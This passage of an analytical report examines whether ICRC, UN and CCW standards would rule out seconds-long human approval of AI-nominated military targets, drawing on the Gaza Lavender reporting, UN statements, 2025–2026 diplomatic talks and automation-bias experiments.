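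Much of the later coverage does not add independent support. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) appeared the same day, but +972 Magazine had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024). According to The Jerusalem Post, a later Washington Post investigation revealed that senior Israeli officers had debated whether the technology's recommendations received enough scrutiny. This new evidence fits the complaint about weak checks, but it does not establish how long any check took. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and found that they used faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a criticism more of how targets were nominated than of how they were approved.

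*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

### Israel's reply

The Israeli military told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate targets, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it also denied using AI to identify members of armed groups or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed in it does not make anyone a confirmed target. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands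 of people in their homes.

The fullest account is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which the Israeli military published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026. It describes three human decisions. An intelligence analyst identifies the target after independently examining any suggestion from the software and the sources behind it. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, with legal and other advice. Staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each attack separately. Analysts may not identify a target based solely on the software, "regardless of how accurate" it is.

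As written, this procedure comes close to the ICRC's rule that users must not rely on outputs alone. If the army followed it, B.'s twenty seconds would have been only the first of several human assessments. But B. said that a match in the software and a male voice were enough to permit an attack once someone had looked at the civilian harm.

Most of the army's reply describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, because armies do not always follow their own procedures, and the officers said their army had received permission to skip the checks. The army does not give figures for how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how many they reject, which could strengthen its case. It also says the tools reduce errors but provides no data to show this. In the Washington Post's investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, the army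 said the tools had "minimised collateral damage", and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

The army's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage and slides obtained by +972 Magazine. He was a serving officer describing, before the war, the kind of scoring that the army later said it did not do. He may have meant an earlier program than Lavender, since he said that the army had first used it in May 2021. He also insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", so the lecture supports the officers' account of the scoring but also the army's account of its rule on human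 decisions.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests about what the software does. The army says that the Gospel, which it calls by its Hebrew name, Habsora, suggests objects for an analyst to look into. In its analysis of the reporting, the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) similarly describes the Gospel and Lavender as helping to combine intelligence into target profiles. The two sides mainly dispute how thoroughly a person examined what the software put forward.

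### The rapporteurs' statement

The five rapporteurs issued their statement as a UN press release on 15 April 2024, twelve days after the investigation appeared. They were:

- Balakrishnan Rajagopal, on the right to adequate housing;
- Francesca Albanese, on the Palestinian territory occupied since 1967;
- Reem Alsalem, on violence against women and girls;
- Michael Fakhri, on the right to food;
- Paula Gaviria Betancur, on internally displaced people.

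The special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, the post from which Heyns had raised the dignity objection, was not among the experts who issued the statement. Their mandates help to explain why they focused on "domicide", the systematic destruction of homes, and mentioned software only as one possible cause.

The rapporteurs wrote that, "if proven true", the revelations about the three programs, "combined with lowered human due diligence" to avoid or minimise harm to civilians and infrastructure, would help to explain the number of deaths and the destruction of homes. They also called the use of AI "purported" and "alleged". This caution was appropriate because they cited no evidence of their own about the software. One of the programs they named was Where's Daddy?, which +972 Magazine said it had been the first to reveal.

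The UN experts attached the condition "If proven true" only to what they wrote about AI. They called the destruction a crime against humanity without that condition, and referred to war crimes and "acts of genocide" that Albanese had described in a recent report. Most of their accusations therefore do not depend on the investigation into AI use being correct. UN News' *Gaza*, a report on the statement, mentions the "alleged use" of AI but omits "If proven true", and its headline describes the experts as condemning the "AI role in destruction".

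The rapporteurs criticised human conduct when they wrote of "lowered human due diligence". They did not claim that the software killed anyone on its own. Their wording about avoiding or minimising harm follows the duty of precautions, and the same criticism would apply to an army that wrote its target lists by hand and then checked them carelessly. The word "lowered" also implies that the army used to take more care. The old incrimination process would have been an obvious comparison, but the rapporteurs did not mention it, the twenty seconds or the check for a male voice.

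The experts wrote that more than 15,000 people had died in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to have relied largely on AI to select targets. They were "especially concerned" about night attacks with unguided bombs on the family homes of suspected operatives. They also cited the bombing of high-rise and public buildings as "power targets", apparently to shock the population. They wrote that 60 to 70 percent of all homes in Gaza had been damaged or destroyed, and that this had also taken away people's memories and hopes, and their ability to enjoy their rights to food, water, health, privacy and education.

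These deaths are only loosely linked to AI. The rapporteurs called the 15,000 deaths "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", but that is almost half of the 33,000 people they listed as killed, some of whom were presumably fighters. The officers said the army began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically only about two weeks into the war. Some of the 15,000 had died by then, and others died in building strikes unrelated to Lavender. The Gospel may have nominated some of those buildings as targets, but the statement does not separate the effects of the two programs.

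The rapporteurs demanded that Israel and the countries that had supported the war take part in a "reparative approach" to rebuilding Gaza. They did not ask Israel to stop using the software, publish its review procedures or let outsiders inspect them. TBS's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* (2024), a news report of 4 April, quotes the academic Marc Owen Jones, who had already gone further, seeking a moratorium on AI in the war.

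The same report includes a comment by Ben Saul, the special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, who did not sign the later statement. Saul said the reported decision to accept 15 or 20 Palestinian deaths for every junior Hamas operative might be a violation. His objection concerns proportionality and would be just as strong if analysts had picked every operative by hand. It also relates indirectly to rapid approval, because a fixed allowance of deaths saves the time an officer would need to weigh each attack.

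### How the allegations hardened

The Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices, whose members were then Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka, considered the same reports that autumn. The General Assembly set up the committee in 1968. Israel has never given it access to the occupied territories, so it worked from meetings in Geneva and Amman and from published material.

The UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024, A/79/363) discusses AI only in paragraph 11. Relying on "credible media reports", the committee wrote that Israel had lowered its criteria for selecting targets and accepted more civilian casualties for each fighter. These directives reportedly let the army quickly generate tens of thousands of targets and track them to their homes. The committee added that AI had purportedly sped up decisions so much that soldiers were authorising strikes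 "in a matter of seconds".

The committee's version goes a little further than B.'s account, because someone who reads only that version would think the whole decision took seconds. B. spent twenty seconds confirming that a nominated person was male, but permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm.

The committee listed seven press articles in support, but they provide less evidence than seven independent reports would, because three are from +972 Magazine and a fourth is the Guardian report that used the magazine's interviews. For the passage on speed and home-tracking, the committee cited the rapporteurs' April statement, which was conditional ("If proven true"). The committee used "reportedly" and "purportedly" earlier in the paragraph, but concluded without qualification that the approach "systematically disregards" Israel's obligation to distinguish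 civilians from combatants and to take adequate safeguards.

In a November press release about its report (UN, 2024), the committee referred to Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight" as a fact. It did not mention any new evidence or Israel's account of the three human decisions, which had been public since June.

Albanese discussed the three programs again in her 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council on companies that do business with Israel (A/HRC/59/23). In paragraph 42 she wrote that the Israeli military had developed them "to process data and generate lists of targets". She did not qualify this with "alleged" or "if proven true", although one of the sources she cited was the conditional statement she had signed a year earlier. She also cited Human Rights Watch's 2024 study, so she had more to rely on than in April 2024.

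Her report is more useful on who supplies the computing, which the earlier texts had ignored. She wrote that Israel's internal military cloud overloaded in October 2023, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon then provided cloud and AI infrastructure. She did not show that Lavender ran on their servers. She also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the American software company Palantir had provided technology for automated battlefield decision-making. Before the report came out, Palantir (2025) wrote to her denying that it had supplied technology for the Gospel or Lavender, or been involved with either. She did not claim in paragraph 42 that it was involved, but she mentioned the company immediately after the two programs, and a quick reader could easily connect them.

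### The grounds of objection

The table covers only what each text contains about the AI systems.

| Text | Dignity | Right to life | Precautions | Scale of destruction | Adequate review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapporteurs' statement, UN, April 2024 | No | Not by name; it cites deaths | Yes, "lowered human due diligence" | Yes, the main ground | More than the army did |
| Special Committee's report, UN, September 2024 | No | Not by name; "indiscriminate loss of life" | Yes, together with distinction | Yes | "Adequate safeguards", undefined |
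| Special Committee's press release, UN, November 2024 | No | Not by name | Yes, together with distinction | Yes, with heavy bombs | More than "minimal human oversight" |
| Albanese's report, paragraph 42, UN, 2025 | No | Not by name; "unlawful use of force" | No | Not in this paragraph | Nothing |

The human rights experts listed about a dozen rights that people in Gaza could no longer enjoy, from land to self-determination, but did not name the right to life. The omission is odd because the right to life is the one most directly at stake, and the Human Rights Committee had already connected it with autonomous weapons. The omission matters little for whether attacks are lawful, which humanitarian law mostly settles, but more for the duty to investigate deaths. None of the four passages calls for an investigation, which could have established how long officers spent on each nomination.

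The words "lowered", "adequate" and "minimal" all compare Israel's review with a better one that the texts do not describe. An officer who wanted to comply would learn that he should do more than B. did, but not whether he should read the raw intelligence, look for a second source or refuse to handle dozens of names a day. The old incrimination process and Israel's own published procedures were possible standards, and using either would have made it possible to state exactly which steps the officers had reportedly skipped.

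The experts' accusation of genocide may explain why they did not go into this. In her UN report of March 2024, Albanese argued that Israel was committing genocide, citing evidence that included hunger, destroyed hospitals and officials' statements. The Special Committee wrote of a "possibility of genocide" in 2024, and the summary of the UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2025) refers to "the ongoing genocide". If a state intends to destroy a group, checking each target more carefully does not make its campaign lawful. The proper length of a review is therefore a minor matter to someone who has concluded that a state is committing genocide. It is still important for every other army that uses such software, but these texts contain little guidance on it.

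The UN experts' statement on AI in Gaza does not use the word "dignity" because the experts wrote on behalf of civilians. The dignity objection is strongest for a lawful target whom the attacker has correctly identified, in this case an actual Hamas fighter. Even when the experts criticised the bombing of suspected operatives at home, they objected to the danger to others "in or around that home" and did not suggest that the army had wronged the operative by the way it selected him. One signatory, Gaviria Betancur, had appealed to dignity a month earlier, in March 2024, when she deplored the treatment of displaced people in Gaza.

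The objection to treating people as data points would have applied to far more people, since Lavender reportedly scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, most of whom the army never nominated as targets. The Special Committee mentioned in passing that the systems rely on mass surveillance. Albanese objected to the surveillance itself, as part of a system that discriminates against Palestinians. Her objection is close to one based on dignity in the sense of equal worth, but it would not apply to an army that scored everyone by the same criteria.

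The officers' own statements lent support to both objections. One said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", and another called the junior militants "garbage targets". B. defended the software because he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Heyns had conceded in 2013 that machines do not act out of revenge, which is also B.'s argument for the software. But Heyns had also feared that killing by machine would make people value life less, and B.'s last remark is some evidence that machines can make killing easier even when a person still approves each target.

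## Government talks on military AI and autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026

The ICRC and the UN's human rights experts can recommend rules, but only governments can make them. In 2025 and 2026 governments discussed military AI and autonomous weapons in two forums. The UN General Assembly took up military AI in general, including decision support, but has so far produced only reports and discussion. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could adopt a binding treaty, but their talks are about autonomous weapons and don't cover software whose targets a person approves.

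### The Secretary-General's report

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, on 24 December 2024. According to the United Nations disarmament office's summary, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views, with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That scope allowed for views on decision support, and the ICRC submitted its sixteen recommendations in its reply.

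Guterres published the results in June 2025 as UN report A/80/78. Most of it summarises what states wrote, but the last twelve paragraphs are his own.

The summary comes closest to the dignity objection in one sentence on ethics, which records that several states noted AI could "diminish the scope for compassion, moral reasoning and human judgment". Heyns had said much the same about autonomous weapons, but these states were discussing military AI in general, so their concern extends to the officer who reads the courier's score. The word "dignity" appears only in a list of priorities for future talks, which includes "protecting human dignity and human rights" but does not explain what that would require of an army that uses nomination software.

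The summary gives more space to human judgement. Many states stressed human control and responsibility at all times, and the summary records the view that AI tools should not replace human decision-making. Other states answered that terms such as "meaningful human control" were not defined well enough, and that this term could unduly restrict military AI. They have a point about the definition, since neither the ICRC nor the Human Rights Council has said how much thought an approval requires. But the law of war already relies on words like "feasible" and "excessive", which armies apply without precise definitions.

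The states also listed automation bias among the technical risks and attributed it to "insufficiently trained human operators". Besides poor training, the ICRC blames stress, opaque software and errors that spread from one system to the next, none of which an army can remove by training its officers.

In his own paragraphs of the report, Guterres called human responsibility and accountability the chief challenge. He wrote that reported uses of AI in current conflicts raise concerns about human control, without naming a conflict. He also called machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives" politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. Software that nominates targets does not have that discretion as long as an officer makes the decision. Guterres did not mention decision support, human judgement or dignity in these paragraphs, and the report's statements on those subjects come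 from governments.

He was no more specific that September, when he told the Security Council that humans must "always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", as UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* reports. An officer who approves forty names without reading them still retains that authority, even though he does not exercise it.

Some of the replies submitted for the Secretary-General's report were more direct. In an annex to the report, Austria asked for measures and guardrails on AI in decision-support systems to secure accountability and reduce algorithmic bias. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* named decision support for the use of force as one of three pressing subjects. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, in a submission summarised by WILPF (2025), said that the use of force requires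 human emotion as well as judgement. It also warned of "digital dehumanisation", a phrase that is close to the complaint about treating people as data points but that the Secretary-General did not adopt.

He recommended that states set up a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Some states had told him that a new process would be inappropriate for now.

### Resolution 80/58 and the June exchange

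On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly agreed to something much smaller. Resolution 80/58 provided for a single three-day meeting in Geneva. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the meeting was open to all states, the ICRC, academics, campaigners and companies, and UNODA would afterwards write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee. The sponsors told the other delegations that they proposed a "gradual step by step approach" and did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript.

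According to the United Nations, 167 states voted in favour of holding the non-binding meeting, five abstained, and Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Israel and the United States are the two governments whose targeting software is best known. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

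Argentina abstained. In its earlier reply to the Secretary-General, it had asked for a guarantee of "significant human control" but also warned against general or premature rules that limit legitimate defensive technology. Many of the states that praise human control may be no more willing than Argentina to write it into law.

There was also little reason to expect much from the format. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the UN does not usually televise informal consultations and that this one only had to produce the factual summary.

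The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) gives the fullest account in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States was among the countries that stayed away. Many of the governments and organisations attending said military AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for informed human judgement, which raises the risk of needless civilian deaths. India, usually wary of new rules, said responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". It wanted human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle", according to NDTV.

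The participants agreed on very little about remedies. They considered a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Read literally, that pledge would go further than anything the ICRC recommends, because it would stop AI from nominating targets even if an officer made the final decision. But a state could ignore it without breaking any law. Russia's representative was, in Klare's words, "adamantly opposed to any binding measures".

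Most participants thought more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the exchange as a possible first step towards a permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make that difficult.

### Maven in Iran

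By the time of the exchange, the United States and Israel had carried out air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026, and US forces had used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets. Human Rights Watch adds that the system, made by Palantir, reportedly worked with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. US forces are said to have used the two together to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. If so, the software assisted with two of the steps that NATO doctrine assigns to different staff.

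Senior American officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's pace and scale, and use of the system surged, according to Defense Department figures. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties.

According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the American account, the technology identifies "potential targets" and accelerates decision-making. The word "potential" implies that people still had to decide, but the summary does not include who reviewed a nomination, how long they took or what other evidence they had to consult. Those details matter more than the tempo of the whole campaign, because an army with enough reviewers can attack many targets a day and still review each one carefully, while an army that attacks only a few may not review them at all. In Gaza, an officer described how he checked each name, but Human Rights Watch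 cites no such testimony from an American officer. The Iran reports are therefore good evidence that US forces relied heavily on the software, but weak evidence that they approved targets quickly.

Human Rights Watch raised Maven in a briefing it wrote for the June talks. Klare also gives Maven as an example of the systems that experts described to the meeting, although he does not report whether any speaker mentioned Iran. No American delegate was there to explain how the review worked.

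### The calls for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch focused its briefing on software that helps people decide whom to attack and did not cover autonomous weapons. It made two arguments relevant to rapid approval.

The law requires only feasible precautions, so an army that approves targets in seconds might argue that it had only seconds to verify them. Human Rights Watch replies that a shortage of time is no excuse when the army created it, for example by choosing software that shortened the time available.

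This argument is strong against an army that attacks a sleeping courier on a night it chose. It is weaker when the enemy forces a quick decision, for example when a rocket launcher will move within minutes. An army could also reply that speed is itself a military advantage. Human Rights Watch cites a definition of feasible precautions, from a protocol to the CCW, that expressly includes military as well as humanitarian considerations. The organisation supports its view of self-imposed pressure with legal scholarship but no court ruling, so a government may dispute it.

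Human Rights Watch gives the British army's Project ASGARD as an example of how armed forces promote speed. The army tested this prototype targeting network during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality.

The other argument is that decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to assist. The organisation cites automation bias, statistical guesses that seem more certain than the data justify, and several kinds of opacity. The algorithm may be impossible to interpret, its data may be undisclosed, or its components may interact in ways nobody can trace. The maker may also keep the design secret, or the army may never have trained its staff to ask how the system works. Human Rights Watch writes that an officer in this position applies the law to "a representation of the situation"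 that he cannot test.

If that is right, more time alone would not help, and the argument supports the ICRC's demand for other sources more than it supports any minimum time.

Human Rights Watch therefore asked for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", a demand it shares with the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Before lifting the moratorium, states would have to keep systems within their users' "cognitive capacities", make sure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice, and ensure "deliberative and informed decision-making" whenever armed forces use force. The last condition is the most demanding standard of review in any document from these talks, and it would be hard to meet with rapid approval.

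The ICRC forbids using AI outputs as the *sole* basis for a legal assessment. Human Rights Watch drops the word "sole", apparently to be stricter. But the moratorium leaves a large gap, because an army could answer that its software is only one input to a decision and never "the basis" of it. Israel says roughly this about Lavender.

Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) closes that gap by asking states for a moratorium on AI systems "for the use of force, for example in decision support systems", until there are international rules and effective safeguards. The moratorium would apply no matter how much weight the officer gave to the score, and companies would also have to stop supplying such systems. However, the wording also seems to cover software that estimates civilian harm or warns an officer about families nearby, which the ICRC wants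 armies to have.

Privacy International also focused more on the data than on the officer. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), delivered on the second day, it argued that military systems now depend on all kinds and sources of data, not just traditional intelligence. It treats privacy as a core human right that any regulation of military AI must protect. This turns part of the complaint about treating people as data points into a legal claim, because the right protects everyone the army scores, including the many it never nominates as targets. Human Rights Watch listed dignity among the rights at stake and wrote that many of its human rights concerns about autonomous weapons also apply to other military AI, but it did not develop the dignity argument for decision support.

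### The CCW draft and who it leaves out

The expert talks under the CCW have a longer history and a narrower subject. The experts' mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", meaning without settling whether it would be binding. They worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their Dutch chair kept updating. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the draft as it stood in December 2025.

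Support was growing for a two-tier structure. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and restrict all others. They had not agreed which weapons belong in which tier.

The draft's central phrase is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Control is, roughly, the ability to direct or stop the weapon, and judgment is a person's assessment of whether the attack is lawful. "Context-appropriate" means that how much of each is required depends on how the weapon is used. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea may need little supervision, for instance, while one that looks for fighters in a town would need much more. The chair introduced the phrase as a compromise between states that demanded "meaningful human control" and states that preferred to speak of human involvement. Most endorsed it, but India and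 Israel had reservations, including about whether it would apply at every stage from design to use.

States disagreed about whether humanitarian law requires human control and judgement. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that it already does, at least implicitly. The United States considered human control and judgement useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal requirement.

This dispute matters for decision support, although that is not the draft's subject. If humanitarian law requires human judgement, it does so for every attack, so the officer who approves the courier as a target must exercise it too. On the American view, the officer must still verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians, but no separate rule requires a certain quality of human thought. The Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee had left open whether international law requires human oversight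 in targeting, and the CCW experts did not settle the question.

The draft's rules would not apply to that officer. States were working from a description of autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so a system that needs a person to approve each target before an attack is outside the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to narrow the definition further, to weapons that perform all three functions, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

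China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal". The ICRC suggested clarifying that the description also covers weapons whose use does not result in death, and the idea received wide support.

Bruun and colleagues report no comparable argument about how much a person has to do before it counts as intervention. That is the part of the definition that matters for rapid approval. Under the December 2025 wording, one click would apparently have counted as intervention.

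### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The experts' mandate was due to end in 2026, and the parties to the CCW had to decide in November what should follow. The majority wanted to negotiate a treaty, but in September Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The Review Conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

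Most of the bargaining took place in private. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reconstructs how the text changed. He favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him, but his account is detailed and the final wording supports it.

| When | Proposed wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it |
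| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | The duty to negotiate was in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer necessarily a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left for later |
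| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, and no mention of prohibitions |

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any one of them can block a protocol. They therefore have no duty to negotiate a treaty, and they will miss the 2026 deadline for one that Guterres and the ICRC's president had set and pressed again in August.

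The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". That description is generous but has some basis, because the new mandate is for an instrument, while the old one covered only "elements of an instrument". The ICRC said it "regrets" that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

According to Jurist, the opponents gave somewhat different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's head of delegation also reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

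The majority replied that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the 128 parties to the CCW as supporting negotiations on one or at least open to them.

Russia's argument has some basis, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, whatever carries it out. But combined with the American view that human control is not a legal requirement, it implies that an army may let a weapon choose whom to kill, provided the attack complies with the other rules. The dignity objection is to such attacks, and voluntary norms would not make them unlawful.

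The majority could now pursue a treaty in another forum. States agreed the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN, and the General Assembly can act by vote. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025. Austria's draft of it had received 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots, the draft stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", a phrase broad enough to include an officer's approval. Any new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States could stay out.

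## Whether the requirements would rule out approvals made in seconds

None of the main ICRC and UN human rights documents sets a minimum time for reviewing a nominated target. Their requirements could still rule out approvals made in seconds, if nobody can meet them that quickly.

Suppose an army's software nominates 1,000 people as fighters, but 10 percent of them are civilians. One officer reviews the list and spends 20 seconds on each name. This example is hypothetical, though its figures resemble those reported from Gaza.

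### A thousand nominations

The officer finishes in 5.6 hours. At ten minutes per name, the same list would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The number of civilians the officer wrongly approves as targets is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of nominations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *d* is the chance that the review catches an error. If *d* is 0.2, the officer approves 80 civilians. If *d* is 0.8, he approves 20. Ten minutes per name would save 60 people if it raised *d* from 0.2 to 0.8, but nothing in the formula guarantees that more time has this effect.

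Commanders also influence *e* when they set the cut-off score. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If that is right, a higher cut-off might have helped more than a slower review. With 1,000 nominations, halving *e* to 5 percent saves as many civilians as raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.6.

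The formula doesn't count the people who die because they were near a target or the real fighters whom a suspicious officer rejects.

The time needed is largely a matter of staffing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors have serious consequences, states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time the reviewers have. Beyond that limit, some outputs get no review or each gets a shallower one, and the chance of catching an error falls. At ten minutes per name, one officer can review 48 names in an eight-hour shift, and 21 officers could finish the whole list in that time.

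### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment that tried to measure how people respond to wrong advice from a machine. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

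Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted chance of switching was 19 percent for people with the least familiarity with AI, 29 percent for those with some familiarity, and 22 percent for the most familiar. People also switched slightly more often in harder rounds. Switching was sometimes correct, so these figures measure reliance on advice, not mistakes.

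Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To isolate mistakes, they looked at easier rounds in which participants could see enough of the aeroplane to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of decisions and civilians in 18.2 percent. Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, a pattern known as algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement even when a machine is more reliable.

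The cadets' result is encouraging for armies, but the setting was favourable. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer with a list of nominations sees the machine's answer first. The cadets also judged pictures of aeroplanes, with nobody's life at stake.

A more realistic study also found little sign of blind trust. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers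 than from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

The study is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. It also compares trust in two sources and does not test whether people can identify the wrong nominations. An officer may distrust the software and still be unable to tell which 100 names are mistakes.

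Participants in other experiments deferred to AI advice much more easily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in one experiment and 423 in another. Participants saw eight images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, each for 650 milliseconds, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile.

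When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent. They had unlimited time to think but could not see the marked image again. The researchers designed the task to make people unsure and did not try to imitate real military procedures, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how people in an army would respond.

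In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) varied the time directly. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time, close to the invented army's 90 percent.

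The system's help raised people's average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, and it helped most when they had only two seconds. But people using the system did worse than the system alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. When the system was wrong, its advice cut people's accuracy by 44 percent if they had two seconds and by 31 percent if they had ten. That difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment shows that people miss a machine's errors but not that they miss more when rushed.

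Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

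The officer could easily have a similar start. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong at random, the first ten have about a one-in-three chance of all being correct. He would then have a reason to relax before the first mistake appears. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

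*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to measuring *d* as the formula defines it, although it studied teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Given a list of 100 civilians and 900 fighters, an officer with the same record would approve 56 of the civilians and reject 90 of the fighters.

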